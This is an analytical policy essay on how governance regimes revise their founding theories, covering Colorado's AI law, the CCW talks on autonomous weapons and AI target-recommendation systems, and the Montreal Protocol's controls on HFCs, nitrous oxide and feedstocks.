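Colorado is evidence against the hypothesis that regimes keep their founding theories. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes a change from an anti-discrimination framework to narrower transparency rules. This is the deepest kind of revision because it changed the regime's purpose, which is now mainly to prevent unexplained and unreviewed decisions, even though the category it regulates stayed nearly the same.

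Colorado's experience does not support the more hopeful idea that regimes follow the evidence, because legislators largely abandoned a theory that nobody had refuted. Researchers would miss what went wrong there if they counted every change of theory as successful learning, or if they counted a regime as failing only when it kept its theory.

Colorado's law was probably easier to change because companies had not yet carried out years of impact assessments, no staff had built careers on reading them, and few consultants depended on them for income. New York City's law, which did create a market for auditors, has survived two critical reviews. This contrast fits the theory of path dependence, but the two laws differ in other ways. Publishing a ratio is cheap and easy to avoid, so employers had much less reason to fight New York City's law than Colorado's.

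The theory of algorithmic discrimination also did better in Illinois. The state amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment and to require notice, effective January 2026, as the Washington Legal Foundation notes. This put the rule into an existing civil rights statute instead of a separate regime for AI.

Colorado will find it harder to learn whether its first theory of AI risk was right. From 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases he brought and how many companies he gave time to correct a violation. Neither number measures whether software rejects one group more often than another. The impact assessments might have produced such comparisons, at least inside the companies. Without them, the evidence will have to come from researchers, or from rejected applicants who receive a notice, suspect discrimination and can afford to sue.

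## Do the autonomous weapons talks cover AI that recommends targets?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which attack without a person's approval, since 2014. They have paid much less attention to decision-support systems, military software that proposes or ranks targets for a human who decides whether to attack. Colorado's new act bars a person who reviews a loan refusal from simply defaulting to the software's output, but no treaty has a comparable rule for an officer who approves a bombing target that software has proposed.

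### Talks that need everyone's consent

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which governments adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Members agreed to the laser protocol in 1995, before any army had used such lasers widely, so they can restrict a weapon early. But the 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main countries that have used this rule to block negotiations on a binding treaty.

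Members decided in 2013 to hold expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and later set up a formal group of governmental experts. In 2023 that group agreed that states should limit the weapons' targets and the duration and scope of their operations. Later that year members asked it to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty.

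The group met formally for 30 days over the next three years, working from a draft by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. Its report, officially adopted on 4 September 2026, defines autonomous weapons, affirms that the law of war applies to them and requires human control and judgement.

Negotiators cut a lot from their report in the last week of the talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version leaves out ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, and the requirements that a weapon be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted the negotiators' report to serve as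 the basis for a treaty.

### Where a human enters the targeting cycle

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the draft definition in September 2025 covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target, and delegates argued over whether to add "identify". The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), added the word. It describes a system, made up of one or more weapons and other technology, that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

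The definition excludes a weapon if people choose its specific target in advance. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), the United States gave the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The American military calls the missile semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires the missile at it, and autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and find a tank.

Decision-support software falls outside the definition for a similar reason, which is easiest to see by following a target through the process that NATO uses. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes it in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). In simplified form, the stages are:

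1. Political leaders decide what kinds of targets the force may consider.
2. Analysts look for possible targets and assemble information about each one.
3. Staff test the intelligence and decide whether the target is a lawful military objective.
4. They nominate the approved targets and rank them.
5. Immediately before the attack, the crew confirms that the person or object in front of them is the approved target.
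6. The crew attacks.

Software can do much of the work in stages 2 to 4. It might compare phone records with drone images, give each building a score and send the highest-scoring ones to an officer. If the officer approves a building and a pilot bombs it, humans have intervened in both selecting the target and attacking it. The program also has no weapon attached. It may have identified the target, but it has done nothing else the definition requires.

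The definition can produce odd results. Israel's Harpy, one of Sari's examples, is a flying munition that circles over an area, searches for radar signals that match its library and dives on the source. It meets the definition because it selects its own target, even though it only attacks radars. A program that lists people for an air force to kill doesn't meet it, as long as someone approves each name.

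The definition sets no minimum time for that approval. Suppose software proposes 100 targets a day. At 20 minutes per target, checking them takes about 33 hours, more than four officers can do in an eight-hour shift. At 20 seconds per target, one officer finishes in about 33 minutes. Under the definition, the system is not an autonomous weapon in either case, because a human makes the decision.

### Does the September text reach the software anyway?

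In general, the talks almost certainly do not cover AI that recommends targets. When In den Bosch presented the report to members, he listed its subjects as the definition, the law of war, human control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He did not list decision support, and the December draft never mentions it, but some of the wording might affect such software in borderline cases.

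Just before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. What the system was designed for doesn't matter. A drone that normally needs its operator's approval for each strike but can also attack without it would probably count as an autonomous weapon, even while the operator keeps approving strikes. The text could therefore cover targeting software built into a weapon, though not a separate program that sends a list of targets to headquarters.

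Another phrase could have the opposite effect. The definition excludes a weapon sent against a "specific group of targets", which In den Bosch said must be a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined". Suppose a program lists 50 vehicles, an officer approves the list in a minute, and drones then hunt those vehicles. The chair's explanation doesn't settle whether such quick approval counts as determining the group. If it does, the software helps exclude the drones from the definition.

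Several delegations had worried about the exclusion for related reasons. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that Bangladesh preferred the wording "group of specific targets", to make clear that a human has chosen every target in the group. Ireland pointed out that an operator's assessment gets less reliable the longer a weapon searches and the farther it travels. Neither country was talking about decision-support software, but Bangladesh's wording would have made it somewhat harder to pass off a machine's list of targets as a human's choice.

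The December draft also asked states to train staff, give them interfaces they can understand, and reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a computer suggests. These measures would suit software that recommends targets, since an officer with a long list of proposed targets needs this help at least as much as the operator of an autonomous weapon does. But the measures applied only to systems that met the definition.

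### What armies admit and what others report

In late 2023 the Israeli military acknowledged using a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to produce targets quickly. Earlier that year, its former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, had said that an AI system produced 100 targets in Gaza in a day, whereas the army had once produced about 50 in a year.

The more serious claims come from the press. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that a sample check had found it wrong about one time in ten, and that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it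 by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examine each target independently. Outsiders can't resolve this disagreement without the military's records.

Ukraine's government promotes Delta, a system that combines reports from drones, satellites and people into one map of the battlefield. Alex Karp, who runs the American software company Palantir, said in 2023 that its software was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, but he was advertising his own product. In early 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that machine-learning software had helped find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked its suggestions.

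Varella (2026) writes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in its war on Iran, and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that it had also used Claude in the operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. She presents this as part of the use of AI for targeting but doesn't say which tasks the model performed. The account of Iran comes from an organisation that campaigns against autonomous weapons.

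Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the US government declared the company a "supply chain risk" when it refused to change them. According to Varella, the military kept using the model during the dispute. The company's limits were roughly the same as those of the diplomats in Geneva, and they still allowed a good deal of military use.

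These sources are strong evidence that armies use software to help find targets. They are much weaker evidence that the software increases civilian deaths, because nobody has published a comparison with attacks that the same army planned without it. An army that finds targets faster may kill more civilians even if each strike is as accurate as before. A policy that accepts more civilian deaths would also increase them, whatever software the army used.

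### Did "killer robots" narrow the debate?

The talks were founded on the theory that the remedy is to have a human decide at the moment of attack. AI that only recommends targets already leaves that decision to a human, so it looks like the safe alternative to an autonomous weapon, and its risks are easy to miss.

Conn (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warns that a focus on lethal autonomous weapons may lead people to overlook risky systems. One example is decision support, which could greatly increase civilian deaths even with humans in charge. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore made a similar case in 2024. The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), worry that the speed and volume of a machine's suggestions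 can erode the judgement of the people who formally decide.

The narrow framing kept software that recommends targets out of the mandate, and therefore out of the formal drafting, but people at the talks knew about the problem. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots raised the use of decision-support systems in Gaza in connection with the September 2025 session, according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. The programme for the final session, on the website of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), includes a side event with "Military AI Beyond Weapons" in its title.

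One decent argument for leaving this software out of the talks is that it needs different rules from weapons. The December draft would have states limit the area in which an autonomous weapon operates and make sure they can deactivate it in time. Neither measure would help with a program that produces a list of targets. Rules for that program might require testing its error rate, recording why it proposed a target and giving officers enough time to check. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), who compared the two kinds of system in 2025, treat them as distinct but find that many of their problems overlap. The differences are a good reason to write separate rules for the software, but not to leave it without any.

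Another argument is that the law already covers an officer who relies on software. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. In the shorter article and a longer paper, *Target Selection by AWS*, Sari (2026) divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that this is the particular person or object to attack. When a human chooses the target, people can complete all four tasks before they launch a weapon, but an autonomous weapon has to do the last one itself.

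The duty to verify therefore fits decision support better than it fits autonomous weapons. If Abraham's sources are right about the 20 seconds, though, officers relied mostly on the software and barely checked its results. That may well have broken existing law, but the "feasible" standard sets no minimum time for checking and gives officers little guidance about how far to trust a score. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States also argue that existing law is enough for autonomous weapons. Anyone who rejects that argument for weapons needs a further reason to accept it for decision-support software.

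The practical objection is more convincing. A wider scope could have prevented an agreement, since even the narrow text nearly failed. In March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In September Türkiye joined the consensus but insisted that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Adding software that several armies already use in combat would have given these governments more to object to.

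The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) failed to get even some limits on the weapons themselves. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The reason for the second restriction was that a bus carrying soldiers in the morning may be in civilian use by the afternoon. Negotiators had already removed that restriction from an earlier draft.

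### Forums with a wider subject

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea launched in The Hague in 2023, cover military AI in general, including decision support. About 60 countries endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. Fewer countries signed the closing declaration at the third, in Spain in February 2026, and the United States and China did not sign.

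The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but they aren't binding. In December 2024 it passed one on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, which led to a two-day meeting in New York the following May. It passed another that month on AI in the military domain, which asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The General Assembly thus put targeting software on its agenda, but separately from autonomous weapons and at a much earlier stage.

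### Two more years of experts

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters.

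Members instead gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. According to an explainer by Anews, the group will continue to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. It is due to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

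The result is closer to what Russia wanted than to what Austria wanted. In September, Russia had said the expert group should remain a forum for discussion, while Austria had argued that another mandate to deliberate would resolve nothing. The new mandate runs until 14 years after the first expert meeting and, like the old one, doesn't extend to software that recommends targets to a human.

The CCW meets most of the test for resistance to evidence. Participants knew about reports of harm, and members kept the category unchanged when they renewed the mandate. But the evidence that the software itself causes additional deaths is still disputed, and widening the mandate would have required the consent of the governments that use the software. Their refusal would explain the outcome at least as well as attachment to an old theory.

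If the CCW could have decided by a two-thirds majority, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's members can on some questions, a mandate to negotiate a treaty would probably have passed at the conference. It would have needed 86 votes if all 128 members took part, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty, though some may not have been members. The mandate would still have been for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because that is what the seven countries had proposed. So there is no treaty because of the consensus rule and the military powers, but the drafts leave out decision support mostly because of the framing.

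Suppose the rule had stayed the same but members had given the experts a mandate in 2023 to cover all AI used in targeting. Governments that would not accept an explainability requirement for autonomous weapons would hardly have accepted one for software they were already using. REAIM and the General Assembly took up the wider subject and produced declarations and requests for views, so a wider mandate alone would probably not have led to binding rules. It would more likely have produced a working definition of decision support and a list of possible safeguards that all 128 members accepted, as those 30 days of meetings did for autonomous weapons.

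## How did the ozone treaty change its controls, and what did it leave out?

The members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, can tighten its controls by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus. Governments at the autonomous weapons talks never had that option. The ozone treaty began with a partial cut in a few industrial chemicals. Its members have since agreed to phase out nearly 100 such chemicals and to cut back a group of gases that don't harm ozone. The treaty still doesn't control nitrous oxide, which now does more damage to the ozone layer than any other gas people release.

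Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam, last long enough to drift up to the ozone layer. Sunlight splits them there, and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. The ozone regime was founded on this theory. It controlled CFCs at the factory because nobody can recover a gas that has spread through the atmosphere.

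In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and data sharing but required no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Scientists were still arguing about its cause when negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

### How members change the rules

Article 6 of the Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires members to assess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Three expert panels supply the evidence, one each on atmospheric science, health and environmental effects, and technology and economics. The technology panel is the largest, with 19 members and more than 150 volunteer experts, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Members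 therefore learn what a substitute would cost as well as how much damage a chemical does.

Members can then make an adjustment, which tightens the limits on a substance the treaty already lists. They must receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting and try to reach consensus. If they can't, they vote, and the adjustment needs a two-thirds majority. At first, that majority also had to represent at least half of members' total consumption of the controlled substances, so the heaviest users could together block a change. The 1990 London amendment, published by the Ozone Secretariat, replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other members. An adjustment binds every member without ratification, normally six months after official notice, under the clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

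An amendment can add new substances, but it binds only the countries that ratify it.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that, as of July 2026, members had never taken a formal vote under the Protocol. The two-thirds rule may still have mattered, since a government that holds out alone knows the others could outvote it. It's hard to tell how much, because nobody records the objections that delegates decide not to make.

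The limits apply to a weighted total. Each chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, the damage a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. A country's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports, with each tonne multiplied by that potential. Suppose a country uses 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11, with a potential of 1, and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, with a potential of 0.8. Its total is 1,000 + 400 = 1,400. To halve that to 700, it can keep all its CFC-113 and cut CFC-11 to 300 tonnes. This lets industry start with the uses that are easiest to replace.

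### From half to nothing

The 1987 text froze developed countries' consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then cut it in steps to half of that level by mid-1998. It also froze consumption of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. A clause in the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018) allowed members to cancel the 50 per cent cut by a two-thirds majority that represented two-thirds of consumption.

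Halving emissions could not have stopped CFCs from building up. In the mid-1980s, the world's annual emissions of CFC-11 equalled roughly 7 per cent of the amount already in the air, while only about 2 per cent of that amount broke down each year. Half that amount of emissions, 3.5 per cent, would still have exceeded the losses, so the concentration would have kept rising for decades.

The evidence improved quickly after 1987. Aircraft measurements over Antarctica tied the ozone hole to chlorine, and in March 1988 an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated north. In London in 1990, members agreed to end CFC use in developed countries by 2000. The decision took effect about eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).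 In Copenhagen in 1992, members moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

Members also added chemicals to the list at the same meetings. In London they added ten more CFCs and two solvents. In Copenhagen they added methyl bromide, a fumigant, and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry was using as substitutes for CFCs although they also deplete ozone somewhat. On the four-level scale of revision, these decisions changed numbers and lists. The founding theory didn't need to change, because the new evidence confirmed it and showed that the danger was greater than the negotiators had assumed.

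The results so far are good. According to the 2022 assessment, as summarised by WMO, the UN's weather agency, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*. WMO (2026) also reports that the 2025 ozone hole was among the five weakest since 1992, with a maximum deficit of 36.7 million tonnes of ozone against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. Weather affects the size of the hole in any one year, so levels of ozone-depleting substances are better evidence. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that these levels have fallen by about a third in the Antarctic stratosphere since 2000, measured against the level before the hole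 appeared.

### Kigali and the substitutes

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and don't deplete ozone. Companies adopted them in refrigerators and air conditioners because the treaty was phasing out CFCs and then HCFCs. But some HFCs warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, mainly because HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

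After seven years of negotiation, members meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed on 15 October 2016 to cut HFCs. Each group of countries measures its cuts against its own baseline.

| Countries | Limits begin | Steps on the way | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% in 2045 |
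| India, Saudi Arabia and eight others | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% in 2047 |

The amendment needed only 20 ratifications to take effect, which it did in January 2019. By mid-November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified it, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports. The 22 others include Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Algeria. An adjustment would have bound every member, but it can't add a new class of chemicals.

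The Ozone Secretariat estimates that the amendment will avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. IISD gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5°C for 2100. The Secretariat's estimate in tonnes is less convincing. It says that without the amendment, annual HFC emissions would have grown from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050, and that the amendment will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes by then. If emissions had risen in a straight line, they would have totalled about 86 billion tonnes over those thirty years, so the amendment would have to prevent nearly all of them, even though most developing countries may keep using 90 per cent of their baseline until the end of 2034. The growth figures and the 80 billion tonnes probably come from different projections.

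World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, though part of the fall could be because companies had stocked up before the limits tightened.

On paper, Kigali changed the treaty's purpose, which would be the most fundamental kind of revision. HFCs were the first controlled chemicals that don't deplete ozone, and they harm the climate instead. The Secretariat traces the legal basis for controlling them to the Vienna Convention, which obliges members to protect people and the environment from adverse effects, including those connected with climate change.

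The practical change was smaller. Members were correcting a side effect of their own earlier decisions, and they used the same limits on production and consumption, the same experts and the same fund. They already knew the companies involved, some of which had patented the next generation of refrigerants and stood to gain from the cuts. The treaty still did not cover carbon dioxide or methane. Kigali therefore looks more like an extension of controls to the same industry's next product than a general commitment to protecting the climate.

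The newest refrigerants may cause problems too. Several are PFAS, often called "forever chemicals", and some break down into a persistent acid whose toxicity the panels are now reviewing. In July 2026 the technology panel told members that the public wrongly treats all PFAS as equally harmful, and warned that broad rules could reduce the supply of substitutes. The panel may be right, but this is also the kind of concern one would expect from experts who have spent their careers finding substitutes.

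### The gas that hardly anyone sells

In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs under the treaty. That year, A. R. Ravishankara and two colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported in *Science* that nitrous oxide had become the leading ozone-depleting emission and would probably remain so throughout the century. Members agreed to control HFCs in 2016, but as of 2026 they have no controls on nitrous oxide.

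Nitrous oxide's ozone-depleting potential was about 0.017 in the 2009 study, so roughly 59 tonnes of it do as much damage as one tonne of CFC-11. But human activity releases about 10 million tonnes of it a year, equivalent to some 170,000 tonnes of CFC-11. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, likewise calls it the top ozone-depleting substance still being released, and attributes most emissions to agriculture, including fertiliser and manure.

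The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Global Nitrous Oxide Assessment* estimates that ambitious cuts in nitrous oxide could avoid a 2 to 10 per cent increase in skin cancers by the 2080s, depending on latitude. Cutting carbon dioxide and methane makes ozone loss worse, because carbon dioxide slows the loss by cooling the upper atmosphere and methane helps to offset it. If governments cut both gases but ignored nitrous oxide, much of the world's population could face more ultraviolet light at the end of the century than at the peak of ozone depletion in the 1990s.

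In July 2026 Lesotho proposed that members ask their panels for more information on nitrous oxide, but did not ask for limits. Bahrain, with support from Saudi Arabia and five other countries, replied that members were stretched by their existing duties, that developing countries depend on farming and that other conventions suited the problem better. Contrary to the research, Russia denied any connection between the gas and atmospheric ozone. The EU, Britain, South Africa and Switzerland were open to future discussion. Lesotho withdrew the proposal so that African governments could consult further, and said it hoped to bring it back. In November a group of civil society organisations raised nitrous oxide again in Kigali, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*.

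This case fits the conditions for resistance to evidence quite well. The finding is old, the treaty's experts know it (Ravishankara co-chairs the committee that advises members on monitoring stations), and uncertainty no longer explains the lack of controls. But the founding theory can't be the main reason. Unlike HFCs, nitrous oxide depletes ozone, which is what the treaty was supposed to prevent. The treaty's tools seem to explain more. A limit on production works when a few factories make a product, but nitrous oxide comes mostly from microbes in farm soil, so governments would have to change how millions of people grow food.

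That explanation is incomplete. Methyl bromide is also used on farms, though factories make it. Some nitrous oxide also escapes from factories that make nylon ingredients and nitric acid, and Switzerland argued that industrial uses could fall within the treaty. The treaty already contains a model for such controls, because the Kigali Amendment requires manufacturers to destroy HFC-23, an unwanted by-product, as far as practicable. Lesotho proposed only a request for information, and the difficulty of regulating farms is an even weaker reason to oppose that. Members can address nitrous oxide under the Paris climate agreement, but each government sets its own targets there.

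### Exempt chemicals and missing data

The treaty's limits don't apply to ozone-depleting substances made as feedstocks, raw materials that companies turn into other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that this exemption was based on the assumptions that producers would emit only 0.5 per cent of what they made and that production would decline. Both assumptions have proved wrong. On current trends, producers will emit 3.6 per cent of what they make between now and 2100, which could delay the recovery of ozone at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to a summary in IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

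For every million tonnes of feedstock, that means 36,000 tonnes of emissions instead of 5,000. The treaty's experts attribute the recent growth mainly to demand for two ingredients of non-stick and other fluorinated plastics. In 2024 members adopted a decision on minimising these emissions, but a negotiating group on feedstocks could not agree the following year (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). The damage here comes from an assumption that anybody can check against measurements. The evidence that the assumption failed is recent, so a delay of a year or two doesn't prove much.

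Members report their own production and trade, so the treaty's official data can miss illegal factories. Shrestha (2019), in *Global nations commit to protect climate and ozone layer*, reports that unexpected emissions of CFC-11 rose after 2012 and that the rise was discovered in 2018. By then, members had reported almost no CFC-11 production for years.

NOAA scientists found the rise in CFC-11 emissions by measuring the air at remote stations. They compared how much CFC-11 should break down each year with how much the total actually fell. Suppose, in round numbers, that the atmosphere holds 5.5 million tonnes and a tonne lasts 52 years on average. About 106,000 tonnes should break down in a year, so if the total falls by only 40,000, emissions must have been about 66,000. Old refrigerators and foam still leak, but those leaks should shrink over time, so a rise pointed to new production.

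In 2019 researchers used stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of eastern China, to trace between 40 and 60 per cent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to that region. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen close to their earlier level.

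Research networks and a campaign group found what the treaty's reporting system had missed. This looks like the monitoring problem from the small model earlier, since an authority that relies on reports of legal production will have little data on illegal production. Much of the global increase remained unexplained because researchers could identify sources only where the wind carried enough of the gas to a monitoring station.

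Members know about these gaps. By July 2026 their advisers had identified ten possible sites for new stations in Asia, Africa, the Middle East and South America. Saudi Arabia and India insisted that the stations must be voluntary and must not become a way of policing countries. At the November meeting, members could not agree on how the stations would operate and adopted no decision on monitoring, the Ozone Secretariat reports. They also discussed a gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, encouraged governments to share their measurements voluntarily, and asked for more analysis. So members have accepted outside evidence, but the treaty's rules still don't provide for collecting it.

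### How far the comparison with AI goes

Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who led the UN's environment programme during the negotiations, called Montreal a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to *Climate action whose time is here*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express. The idea is attractive for AI, where governments also have to act before they know the full danger. But controls on CFCs were easier to strengthen than controls on AI are likely to be.

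Relatively few companies made CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone accounted for about a quarter of world production. The most advanced AI models also come from a handful of companies, but a model, unlike a CFC factory, is easy to copy. Anyone with a copy of its weights can run it, and others can often build something similar within a year, so limits on today's leading producers would control less of the danger over time.

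Substitutes mattered even more. People used CFCs to keep food cold, and another chemical could do that. With AI, the dangerous ability is often the one customers are paying for. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, and nobody can replace that skill with a harmless version. The treaty has also had trouble where good substitutes are lacking. Airliners still rely on halon 1301 to put out engine and cargo fires, and the treaty's members have not forced airlines to stop using it. The treaty's fire experts expect aircraft now in production to need it for at least another 50 years, although they think existing stocks could run out around 2035.

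The treaty also pays developing countries for the extra cost of compliance. In November members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years. The technology panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica. Donors had argued that earlier estimates were too high, and the unspent money partly supports that argument. Even so, the fund gives poor countries a reason to accept stricter controls on refrigerants. They would not have that reason with AI, where no comparable fund exists and the main loss may be access to a valuable technology.

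AI differs most from the ozone case in how easily violations can be measured. Gases mix across the planet, so measurements in Hawaii can reveal cheating on another continent. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air. Outsiders may notice AI damage only when it reaches them, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

AI harm also has no common unit. Ozone-depleting potential lets governments compare a spray can with a fire extinguisher, and critics calculate the damage from a gas that isn't on the list. Ravishankara and his colleagues used it to show that nitrous oxide was the treaty's largest omission. Training compute can't do this for AI, because it measures what a developer put into a model, and there is no agreed way to convert between the harms of a break-in, a biased loan refusal and a mistaken target.

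## Can independent scientific panels correct a regime's framing?

The ozone treaty's expert panels answer questions that the treaty's members put to them, and several members didn't want to ask about nitrous oxide. Two international panels that assess AI have more freedom, because the scientists control the content of their reports, which no government has to approve.

To correct a regime's founding theory, a scientific panel needs questions chosen by someone other than the people who wrote the rules. Otherwise, it will mostly study hazards those people already had in mind. It also needs data from outside the regulator, because an agency that doesn't monitor a hazard has no records of it. Finally, people who can change the rules have to act on the panel's findings. These conditions are hard to meet together, since governments listen more readily to a panel they helped to direct.

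### What makes an assessment influential?

In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson compared scientific assessments that governments acted on with others they ignored. They concluded that an assessment influences an audience that considers it salient (relevant to a decision they face), credible (scientifically sound) and legitimate (fair to their interests and views). Audiences differ, so a report by famous scientists from rich countries may be credible everywhere but legitimate only in some places. They also found that the process often matters more than the final document, because officials who take part learn to understand and use the results.

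Peter Haas put more weight on the experts themselves. In a 1992 essay he described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals who share values, policy goals, standards for judging evidence and beliefs about what causes a problem. Politicians facing an unfamiliar problem turn to them for advice. Some of the experts then take positions in ministries and international bodies, where they can put their views into practice.

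A panel that keeps officials at a distance will have trouble influencing them, if Mitchell and his colleagues are right. Haas's account implies that the panel's members could change the rules even if few officials read their report. But the experts he describes agree about causes, so they may spread a regime's founding theory as easily as they correct it.

### Line by line at the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, gives governments a large role. They agree on the outline of each report, nominate authors and comment on drafts. Scientists write the chapters. Government delegates then meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus. Delegates propose changes, and the authors check that the new wording still matches the chapters. The delegates accept the much longer chapters as a whole, without editing them.

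This process can remove a lot of material. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had cut almost three quarters of the summary's section on that topic. They also removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The material stayed in the full chapters, which few ministers read.

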